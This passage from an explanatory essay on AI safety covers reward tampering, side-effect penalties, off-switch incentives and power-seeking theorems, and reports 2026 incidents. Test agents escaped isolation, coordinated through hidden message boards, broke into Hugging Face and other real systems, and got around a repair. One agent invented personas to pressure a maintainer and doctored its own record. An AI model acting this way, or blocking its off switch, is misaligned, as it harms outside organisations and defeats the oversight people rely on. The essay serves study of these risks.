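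The commenter who corrected Byrnes on value functions also doubted the premise that agents learn while in use, since developers mostly train a system and then deploy it. Another commenter argued that repeated updates and new releases would have the same effect in the medium term. Freezing the agent between updates at least gives developers a chance to inspect what changed.

### The argument that an advanced agent would take over its reward

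Byrnes's agent tampers with its reward function to protect what it already values. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would also intervene to get the reward itself. In their example, the box and camera from the previous section, the agent can't tell which of the two numbers its reward depends on. The box always shows correctly how good the world is, so the objective is not at fault.

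To find out which theory is right, the agent holds a piece of paper with a 1 on it up to the camera. The camera records a 1 and the agent receives a reward of 1, which refutes the theory that reward follows the box. No experiment can similarly refute the theory that reward follows what the camera records, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. From then on, the agent tries to make the camera record a 1.

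The Conversation's article explains why this would be dangerous. The agent always tries to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 forever, and it can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the camera has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being destroyed at each step. Cutting this to 1 in a million raises the agent's expected total from 99.90 to 99.99. The gain is tiny, but the agent has no other use for the energy, which people need to live.

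The argument depends on six assumptions, and they are not equally strong.

- *The agent can think of the hypotheses.* It needs to be about as good as a person at coming up with explanations of its reward. People think of the camera hypothesis easily, so this is plausible for an advanced agent. The CoinRun agent, which saw only the game, could hardly have formed it.
- *It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.* An agent that calculates the value of opening a door, as the depot robot did, meets this condition. Current language-model agents often don't, as Engländer and colleagues found when agents ignored solutions in plain sight.
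- *It has no strong built-in preference for the box hypothesis.* Suppose the box shows 0.6, γ = 0.99 and the test costs the agent one step's reward. Without the test, it expects 60 points. With the test, it expects 59.4 if reward follows the box and 99 if reward follows the camera. The test is then worthwhile if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 1.5%. Designers would have to build in a very firm conviction to prevent the test. A language model that already knows what people mean by a good world might have one, which makes this assumption less secure for agents built on language models.
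- *The test is cheap.* A piece of paper costs little, but operators can raise the price by switching off any agent that covers its camera. If the agent finds both hypotheses equally likely, a 25% chance of permanent shutdown is enough to deter it in the same example. This works only if the agent can't run the test unnoticed.
- *Taking lasting control of the reward is possible.* Cohen and colleagues suppose that an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. A robot that can only move parcels has no such choice, whereas an agent with internet access has far more options.
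- *The agent would win a contest with people.* A sufficiently advanced agent would beat people if winning is possible, just as chess engines do. But people start with control of the hardware and the power supply, so the outcome depends on how much more capable the agent is and on when they notice.

The argument is therefore about very advanced agents and depends on its assumptions. If the first four assumptions hold and the last two fail, the agent still has a reason to tamper, but the result might be a useless agent instead of a catastrophe.

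In the interview, Cohen objects to simply telling the agent in words to make the world better, saying that nobody knows how to turn such a sentence into a program that selects actions accordingly. Language models have since weakened this objection because they follow instructions in plain language. But they learn to do so partly from rewards, so the same ambiguity can return in their training.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies, including short-sighted agents and agents that imitate people, and their concerns about each. Short-sightedness helps by making the agent in the example less inclined to run the test. With γ = 0.9, the agent runs it only if it gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 17%, and an agent that counts only its next reward never runs it. Cohen and colleagues also suggest a possible ban on agents that plan over the long term with extensive computation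 in environments that include people.

### Whether agents aim at reward

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its aim. When the depot robot delivers a parcel and earns a point, the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to the delivery. This doesn't by itself make the robot want points. A robot that came to value delivered parcels would reject a plan to edit its own points, because it would predict that the plan delivers no parcels. Similarly, a person can refuse a drug they know would feel wonderful, because of what it would do to their life.

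Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent predicts its future rewards and chooses the actions that maximise them. Turner argues that training by reward need not produce such an agent. Who is right depends partly on how the agent is designed. MuZero's world model predicts rewards explicitly and its search maximises them, so an advanced system built the same way would be closer to the agent in the box example. A network that picks actions directly may not represent reward at all.

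The CoinRun results fit Turner's view, since the actor moved right and the critic assigned high value to the wall. But those agents had no way to tamper with their reward and no information about where it came from, so the results can't show what an agent with that ability and information would do. Byrnes takes a position in between. He argues that training can produce a value function that assigns high value to reward itself, because such a function always fits the history of rewards, but that it doesn't have to. He compares this with people, only some of whom are hedonists.

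If Turner is right, one motive for tampering disappears, but the motive in the fire-exit example remains. A robot that cares only about parcels may still edit its reward function to stop future rewards from changing what it cares about.

### Judging plans by the present objective

*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) proposes current-RF (reward function) optimisation, a design that removes the agent's incentive to rewrite its reward function for a higher score. The agent predicts what each plan would lead to and scores that outcome with its current reward function, even if the plan would change the function.

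Suppose the depot robot could spend one step editing its reward function so that every later step returns 100 points. With γ = 0.9, an agent that maximises whatever its future reward function returns scores this plan at 0 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 and delivering parcels at 10. An agent with the new design scores plans by the number of parcels delivered. Even if it kept delivering after the edit, the plan would score only 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it doesn't edit.

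The design can create a different problem when the designers want to change the function. Suppose they plan to add a rule about the fire exit that would cut deliveries to 0.8 per step. By the present function, the future is worth 10 without the rule and 8 with it, so the robot gains by preventing the update. Designers can remove this reason by having the robot plan as if it will always follow its present function, whatever happens to the code. Both futures then score 10. (A later section takes up agents that accept correction.)

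The robot could also leave the reward function unchanged and feed it false information. If the function counts barcode scans, the robot can wave a printed barcode in front of the scanner. The current-RF design does not prevent this, because the robot's current, unedited function will give the plan a high score.

In 2012, Hibbard proposed to remedy this by defining the objective over the agent's model of the world instead of over its sensor readings. The robot predicts that waving the barcode will produce a scan, but also that no parcel will reach the shelf, so the plan scores 0. In the box example, such an agent would see no benefit in holding up the paper, provided its objective refers to the world that the box reports on.

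But somebody has to identify "parcel on the shelf" within the world model. That is easy if programmers wrote the model by hand, but a learned model has no labels, and the relevant concept may change as the agent learns. If the designers instead let the agent infer the concept from rewards, they bring back the ambiguity that Cohen and colleagues describe. A commenter on *My AGI Threat Model* concluded that both learning the reward function and writing it by hand are likely to cause trouble.

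## Execution: side effects, irreversible steps and obstacles

A planning agent acts on a plan as soon as it has scored it, usually without anyone checking each step. If the depot robot takes one step per second, it takes 28,800 steps in an eight-hour shift. A supervisor would need 40 hours to check each step for five seconds, so in practice supervisors check a sample of the steps or only the results.

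Errors then build up in the depot itself, because replanning after every step keeps the robot's map up to date but doesn't put the depot back as it was. Suppose the robot brushes against a storage rack on every trip and pushes it a millimetre into the aisle. Each time, the robot correctly observes the rack's new position and plans a good route around it, but after 1,000 trips the rack has moved a metre.

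Replanning also determines what the robot does when something blocks its way. Suppose a supervisor locks a gate for 20 steps because people are working behind it, and the robot's world model represents the lock only as a delay. Once past the gate, the robot can deliver a parcel every step, which with γ = 0.9 is worth 10 points. Waiting scores 0.9²⁰ × 10 = 1.2. A detour across the yard takes 5 steps and scores 5.9. Forcing the gate takes 2 steps and scores 8.1, so the robot forces it.

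If the designers add a penalty of 3 points for forcing gates, that plan drops to 5.1 and the robot drives across the yard, where forklifts are reversing. If they forbid the yard too, it takes the route with the next-highest score. Alignment researchers call this the problem of the nearest unblocked strategy. Each ban works, but the scores still don't reflect the supervisor's reason for locking the gate. Designers can't simply train the robot to stop at obstacles either, because they want it to find a way around a jammed conveyor belt. The robot has to distinguish accidental obstacles from those somebody put there on purpose.

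### Side effects and irreversibility

A side effect is a change to the world that the agent's objective neither requires nor measures. For example, a delivery robot might crack a glass partition while still delivering every parcel. Designers who track only the number of parcels delivered would miss this damage, though they would notice a task failure, such as the robot stopping with a flat battery.

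A step is irreversible if nothing the agent can do afterwards will restore the earlier state. This depends on who is acting and how much time they have. A robot that breaks a window may be unable to repair it, for example, but a glazier can. Some tasks, such as sending an email, are themselves irreversible. A reversible change can also do lasting harm. Anyone can move a pallet away from a fire exit in a minute, but people may be trapped if a fire starts before someone does.

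Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave the example of a robot that knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way across a room. Its designers could penalise broken vases, but they can't list everything in the room that matters. Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty that needs no such list. It takes the form

r − β × d(s, b)

where r is the ordinary reward, s is the state the agent has brought about, b is a baseline state to compare it with (for example, what would have happened if the agent had done nothing), d measures the difference and β sets how much the difference counts.

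### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2019), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, measure the difference by the options the agent has lost:

d(s, b) = the average over all states x of max( R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0 )

R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It shrinks as the number of steps grows and is 0 if the agent can't reach x. Because of the "max", only lost options count, not new ones.

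Suppose a crate stands in the middle of a corridor with three positions, one of them a corner. The robot can push the crate but not pull it, so a crate in the corner stays there. For simplicity, let R be 1 for any position the robot can still move the crate to and 0 otherwise. Pushing the crate away from the corner leaves all three positions available, so d = 0. Pushing it into the corner leaves only one, so d = 2/3. If pushing it into the corner would save enough time to deliver one more parcel, the robot refrains when β is above 1.5.

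A simpler penalty would depend only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. But a robot that had broken one pane of glass would then incur no further penalty for breaking others. Relative reachability penalizes each further break, although less each time. With ten panes, each intact or broken, the robot can reach all 1,024 combinations at the start. Breaking the first pane puts half of them out of reach, the second a further quarter, and the tenth only about a thousandth. If every combination counts equally, a robot that has broken nine panes has almost no reason to spare the last. Designers could weight the combinations differently, but they would then again have to specify what matters.

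### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, look instead at how an action changes the agent's ability to reach other goals. The designers supply n auxiliary reward functions, which the agent learns to estimate but doesn't pursue. In a slightly simplified form, the agent then maximises

r(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

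Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could earn under auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

Suppose the depot robot has two auxiliary goals, carrying things to the office and staying near the charger, and a glass partition blocks its shortest route. With invented figures:

| Action | Task reward | Office goal | Charger goal | Average change | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 0.1 |
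|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go round | 1 | 9.9 | 8.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Break the glass | 2 | 4 | 7 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 1.65 |
| Take a master key | 1.8 | 16 | 9 | 3.5 | −1.7 | 1.45 |

The robot goes round the glass if λ is between about 0.3 and 10. It breaks the glass at lower values and does nothing at higher ones. Designers could start with a λ so high that the robot stands still and lower it gradually, but they would have to recognise when to stop.

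This penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it penalizes the robot as much for taking the master key as for breaking the glass. Relative reachability would not penalize the robot for taking the key. Researchers who worry about AI systems acquiring power therefore find the penalty that counts gains more interesting.

In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent many side effects, which is encouraging because the designers didn't have to know what was worth protecting. But the choice of goals still determines which side effects are penalised. In the earlier example of a neighbour's workshop behind an unopened door, the robot incurs no penalty for wrecking the workshop if none of its auxiliary goals depends on it. Relative reachability would penalise the loss if the robot's world model included the workshop. Neither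 penalty deters the robot from damage that it can't predict.

### Compared with what?

The obvious baseline is the state in which the agent started, but this also penalizes the agent for changes other people make, which gives it a reason to prevent them. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent in a sushi restaurant takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it.

The penalty can instead compare the world with how it would look if the agent had never acted. This avoids that problem but creates another, called offsetting. Suppose the robot earns a reward for rescuing a parcel that is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt. Without the robot, the parcel would have fallen and broken. If the penalty counts the intact parcel as a side effect, the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the parcel back on the belt after collecting the reward.

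The stepwise baseline asks what would happen if the agent did nothing from this moment on. Once the parcel is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so putting it back brings no benefit. Both penalties use this baseline in their published forms. It has two weaknesses:

- If the robot lets go of a trolley at the top of a ramp, almost nothing has changed one step later. The agent has to predict both futures far enough ahead for the crash to show up.
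- Some offsetting is desirable. If the robot opens a fire door to get through, doing nothing afterwards leaves the door open, so the penalty gives it no reason to close the door behind it.

All of this also assumes that doing nothing is possible and harmless. Neither is true for a car in the fast lane of a motorway or an agent halfway through moving a customer database.

### Why the penalties have stayed in small worlds

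Relative reachability compares every state with every other. A robot and three crates on a floor of 100 squares have about 100 million possible arrangements, which makes 10¹⁶ pairs. A neural network can estimate the values instead of storing them, but its errors look like side effects. If each Q value in the table were off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, an action that changed nothing would appear to cause an average change of about 1.1, because positive and negative errors don't cancel when absolute values are averaged.

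*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) took this work further in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life in which an agent can easily destroy the patterns around it. The paper used a single, randomly generated auxiliary goal, and the agents still did their tasks while destroying less. SafeLife is much more complex than a corridor with a crate, but it is still a grid with a well-defined way to do nothing.

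The formula also has loopholes. It counts only the agent's own abilities, and the researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent could keep those the same while building a second agent to act for it. A language-model agent with internet access has no list of states, changes something with nearly every command, and is useful because it changes things, so developers rely mostly on permissions, isolation and other programs that review what the agent does. In the summer of 2026, three organisations discovered that agents they were testing had got past the intended limits.

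### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task asks an agent to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". Under the instructions, a solution counted only if it used one specified weakness, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). By mistake, ExploitGym's makers had included tasks that are impossible to solve that way, an estimated 30–40% of the total. OpenAI adds in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks.

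About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to leave one another messages. Between July 8 and July 13, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents later also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

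Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI connected it with its own agents only on July 20, after an alert about unusual activity the day before. It then stopped the evaluation and locked away the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. (The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.)

Hundreds of agents broke into another company partly because they were wrong about how their work would be scored. They had worked out early on how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but after reading the ExploitGym paper they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

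METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as aiming to help other agents. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, though this overlaps with seeking information about the scorer, since a record of an earlier attempt could serve both. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, which is hard to explain if each agent was only maximising its own score. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together.

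Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR found only three to six that considered telling a human, and none did. METR based these findings on six days at OpenAI's premises and relied for much of the reading on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. METR warns that it may have missed errors or even deception in the model's analysis.

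OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity to measure what the models could do. It also ran them without the system prompts and automatic reviewers it uses in its products, and nobody was monitoring the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI says that its production setup can cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Since it improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident, the second claim probably makes them look more effective than they are.

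Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In May, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to get around its lack of internet access, and other agents soon began leaving notes on a shared server. An alert on June 27 led staff to this message board, but they advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the server, which wiped the messages, and blocked the known route to higher privileges. It resumed testing on July 7, and by the next day agents had got around the repair with a new message board that worked differently.

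### Claude and the real internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. The review found three incidents, each involving a different organisation. These came from six runs, four of them against the same organisation, and the earliest run was in April (Willison 2026, relaying Anthropic's statement). The models had been given a "capture-the-flag" exercise, a standard security test similar to the tasks above, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

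Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the test environment was connected to the real internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that helped run the tests. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards used in released versions, which is normal for such tests. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and an internal research model attacked other outside systems.

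The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers a later and much larger search, which traced every case to evaluations built by the same partner. In the article's interpretation, the models believed what they had been told. If so, they were mistaken about their situation, and the same actions would have been harmless in the simulation they were supposed to be in. That is less alarming than an agent knowingly attacking a stranger, but the effect on the organisations was the same. An agent that finds a working company website where there should be no internet also has some evidence that its instructions are wrong. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks.

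### The UK tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) intended its agents to have internet access. It ran a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks 122 times with seven models, also with the developers' cyber filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, however, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

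In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and shut everything down within about an hour. The investigation has found no resulting real-world harm, but AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

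AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence at a hard task. It had neither told the agents to deceive anyone nor told them not to. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe there was no solution within the permitted scope. But agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and it is arranging a review by METR.

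### Making it worthwhile to stop

Impossible or seemingly impossible tasks played a part in both the OpenAI and the AISI incidents. This may be because, if solving a task is worth 1 point and giving up is worth 0, even a plan with a 0.1% chance of success has a higher expected score than giving up, regardless of its effects on other people. OpenAI is now expanding its use of training that rewards agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

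If a grader gives 0.3 points for stopping, the agent drops every plan with less than a 30% chance of success. That rules out some attacks on other companies, but also honest attempts at hard problems that it had a 25% chance of solving. It still prefers an attack with a 40% chance of success unless something else counts against it. The grader could avoid rewarding agents for abandoning solvable tasks by giving points for stopping only when the task is impossible. But this requires knowing which tasks are impossible, and ExploitGym could only estimate how many of its own were. Even with this change, the attack with a 40% chance would score higher than stopping.

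## Instrumental convergence: why different goals call for the same means

The agents that broke into Hugging Face wanted information that seemed useful for solving their practice tasks. None of them had a goal that concerned the company. An agent with a completely different task could have used the same access or the credentials they took.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued long before any such incident that some means serve almost every goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. In Bostrom's version, which Thorstad quotes, an agent that obtains one of these means becomes more likely to achieve its goal, and this holds for many different goals and situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*,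 lists the five means that Bostrom proposed:

- self-preservation, because an agent that has stopped running can do nothing more for its goal;
- goal preservation, because an agent whose goal changes will stop working towards the old one;
- cognitive enhancement, because better predictions lead to better plans;
- technological advancement, because better tools make more plans possible;
- resource acquisition, because most plans use up energy, money or materials.

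Stuart Russell summed up the case for self-preservation as "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, mentions two more proposed means, information and keeping one's options open, and suggests that many or all of these means are forms of power.

Bostrom paired this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Without the orthogonality thesis, one might hope that a very intelligent system would reconsider its goals and drop the harmful ones, as the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon roughly argue. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reply that people in the past have threatened whole populations without reconsidering their goals in this way.

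### The off switch

Suppose the depot robot delivers one parcel per step, earns 1 point per parcel and plans H steps ahead without discounting. Its world model includes the operator's off switch and predicts a 50% chance that the operator will press it after step 5. The robot could spend its first two steps disabling the switch.

If the agent blocks the switch, it loses two steps and earns H − 2 points. If it leaves the switch alone, it is sure of five deliveries and has an even chance of the rest, so its expected score is 5 + 0.5 × (H − 5). Blocking scores higher when H exceeds 9.

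The designers might respond with a penalty of 50 points for touching the switch:

| Steps planned (H) | Leave the switch alone | Block it | Block it, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.5 | 6 | −44 |
| 100 | 52.5 | 98 | 48 |
| 1,000 | 502.5 | 998 | 948 |

The penalty works at 100 steps but fails at 1,000, because the robot's gain from staying on grows with the number of steps, H, while the penalty stays the same. The two are equal at H = 109. The designers would therefore have to revise the penalty whenever they gave the robot a longer job.

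The 50% chance isn't essential either. If the operator presses the switch with probability p, blocking scores higher (without the penalty) whenever

p × (H − 5) > 2

Over an eight-hour shift of 28,800 steps, a chance of 1 in 14,000 is enough for the robot to block the switch. Discounting future rewards weakens this effect. With no end date and p = 0.5, the robot blocks the switch only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.87.

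The calculation gives the same figures for a robot that earns a point for every square metre it sweeps or every book it sorts, instead of every parcel it delivers. But some objectives give a robot no reason to block the switch. A robot whose whole job is to deliver four parcels gains nothing by blocking the switch, because it finishes before the operator would press it. A robot that earns points for saving electricity gains from being off.

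The calculation also assumes that the robot understands what the switch does, can reach it and scores the future by its own deliveries. An ordinary depot robot doesn't understand what the switch does. Designers can change how a robot scores the future, and a later section describes designs that remove the incentive.

### Counting reward functions

The off-switch calculation concerns one robot with one kind of objective. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what holds across reward functions in general. They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to do well from there:

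POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of V*(s) − R(s)

V*(s) is the highest expected total discounted reward that any policy could earn from s under reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer affect that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an amount per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

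Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is switched off stays in one state forever and gets that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. A robot that can move between two places and stay in either can pick the better one, which raises its average reward to 2/3. With ten places to choose from, the average is 10/11. Power in this sense measures how much a robot's available choices help it get reward, and a robot can have it without controlling anyone.

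The result depends on which reward functions go into the average. If they all rewarded the robot for being off, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted a claim about most reward functions that didn't require guessing how likely each one is. For any reward function, they considered all its relabellings, which assign the same rewards to the states in every possible order.

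For example, suppose the robot has to choose one of three states to stay in for good: off, at the shelf or at the loading bay. The reward function gives 3 for being off, 2 for the shelf and 1 for the bay, so the robot switches itself off. There are six ways to assign these rewards to the three states. The robot switches itself off in the two that give 3 for being off, and stays on in the other four. With 99 places to work instead of two, it would switch itself off in only 1% of the possible assignments.

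The proof pairs up reward functions. Swapping the rewards for "off" and "shelf" turns any function that gives the highest reward for being off into one that gives the highest reward for the shelf. Each function under which switching off is best therefore has its own partner under which staying on is best, so switching off can't be best under a majority of functions. The functions that give the highest reward for the bay have no partner, and staying on is best under those too, so it is best under a strict majority.

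The full theorems apply the same idea to whole regions of the environment. One region contains a copy of another if, after suitable renaming of states, the agent can do there everything it could do in the other. Turner and colleagues prove two things for every discount factor:

- A state with more options, in this sense, has at least as much power as a state with fewer under most relabellings.
- An action that leads to the region with more options is optimal under at least as many relabellings as an action that leads to the region with fewer, as long as the agent can't get into either region any other way.

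The copy condition is hard to satisfy, but it is easier for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, because only the states where they end up matter. Such agents tend to avoid any single state they could never leave, if they have enough alternatives. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one final "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

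More power isn't always worth pursuing, even by this definition. In one small environment, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3, but when rewards are random, the second action is optimal two times out of three. Power is an average, so a few very good opportunities can raise it even when the other action is optimal for most reward functions.

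Turner and colleagues note that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully. They also note that the theorems don't prove that a superintelligent system would seek power or explain when an agent that gains power takes it from others.

### Agents that are trained or make mistakes

Trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theorems to "retargetable" decision procedures, which people can direct towards different outcomes by changing their settings. Useful ways of training AI systems are often retargetable.

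The example with three states shows why the agent doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the robot picks the best-paid state only 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Swapping two states' rewards still swaps the robot's chances of choosing them, so the pairing works as before. In four of the six relabellings, the robot has a 90% chance of staying on. Turner also proves that, as the amount of power at stake grows, a larger share of settings leads to power-seeking.

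In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár studied trained agents. They assume that training gives an agent some goal consistent with the rewards it received, and they show that, under simplifying assumptions, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. In the depot, the goals "deliver parcels" and "carry things to blue shelves" are both consistent with the training rewards, and the robot can do more of either if it stays on.

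In his thesis, Turner concluded from his theorems that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, since most goals conflict with people's. He also estimated a chance of about 70% that unaligned AI wipes out humanity within fifty years, unless the field changes course. Later that year, he argued that reward shapes an agent but does not necessarily become its aim, as the section on learning described. If that is right, his first theorems apply less to trained systems than they seem to, because they assume an agent that maximises the reward function. The extension to retargetable procedures avoids that assumption, but it still counts possible settings and doesn't show which ones developers are likely to choose.

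### Useful for most goals

Thorstad finds three claims in discussions of the thesis, each stronger than the last: that power is useful for most goals, that most agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that Carlsmith's case for an existential risk depends on the third.

The claim about usefulness has the best support. Tarsney models an agent's position as the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. An agent that is still running can usually do nothing and let happen whatever would have happened without it, and it has other options too. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it. Money and energy make the agent more likely to succeed at most things it might try.

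Tarsney then considers an agent with randomly generated goals, assuming that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it values, that no set of goals is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

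Real choices are seldom so clear, because most actions close off some possibilities and open others. Gallow also warns that some definitions make the claim trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, it is useful to everyone, but only in the trivial way that free birthday candles are. If power means having more options, it isn't always useful, because more options take longer to consider and may cause resentment among people who have fewer.

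Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that arguments for instrumental convergence need an account of what it is to promote a goal. For a planning agent, a simple account is that an action promotes the agent's objective if it raises the expected total reward. It is less clear what promoting a goal would mean for a language-model agent that has no explicit value function.

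The case for some of the five means is also weaker than for others. Bales and colleagues report Peter Salib's argument that an AI system considering self-improvement may face much the same alignment problem that people do. If it couldn't control the goals of its improved successor, it would have reason to avoid creating one.

Goal preservation has drawn a different kind of objection. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, but not to keep those goals. If the depot robot gives up delivering parcels and takes up sweeping, it no longer has a parcel goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. The timing problem is that there is no moment at which dropping the goal counts as a failure to take the means to it.

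The argument may well be correct about what rationality requires, but we can't conclude from it what a planning agent will do. Such an agent scores plans before it acts, using the objective it has at that time. If sweeping delivers no parcels, the plan to switch to sweeping scores close to 0, so the robot chooses any plan that delivers some instead, even without a rule against changing goals. The timing problem would matter more for an agent that could revise its goals without first scoring the revision, as a language-model agent might during a long conversation.

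### Pursued by most agents

Something can be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A billion dollars would be useful to Gallow, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to fetch a carton of milk as quickly as possible would be irrational to gather resources first.

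The off-switch calculation has the same structure. The robot blocks the switch because doing so takes only two steps. If blocking it took 60 steps, the robot would leave the switch alone unless it planned more than 125 steps ahead.

Gallow objects to the reply that such drawbacks will be small for a superintelligent agent. A drawback is simply something an agent doesn't want, Gallow argues, so the reply makes an assumption about the agent's desires. This is a fair point about some drawbacks, such as hurting people, which one agent may mind and another may not. It is less convincing about time and the risk of failure, because a better planner can find a quicker and surer way to block a switch, whatever its goal. Bales and colleagues add that people might hand power over voluntarily, because capable systems do useful work with it, and then the agent would face almost no drawbacks.

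#### Biases and not guarantees

Gallow tests the claim by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random and working out which choices those desires are likely to favour. If the agent has n options, an even-handed guess gives each a probability of 1/n, and Gallow calls a higher probability a bias. He finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving the agent's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources.

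Such a bias can be very slight. If the robot has 100 options, a 1.1% chance of choosing one of them counts as a bias towards it. The biases can also conflict. Gallow notes that an action which opens up more choices later is favoured because more plans begin with it, but it may also leave more to chance, which counts against it. He doesn't know which effect is stronger in a particular case.

They can also be very strong. Suppose the robot has 100 complete plans that are all equally likely to be best, and 99 of them begin with fetching the master key. The robot then fetches the key 99% of the time. How strongly random goals favour getting the key therefore depends on how many plans need it, and that number depends on the depot, so no general theorem can provide it.

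Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion by proving that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict an agent's choices when we know almost nothing about its goals. To see why, suppose one of four outcomes will happen. An agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

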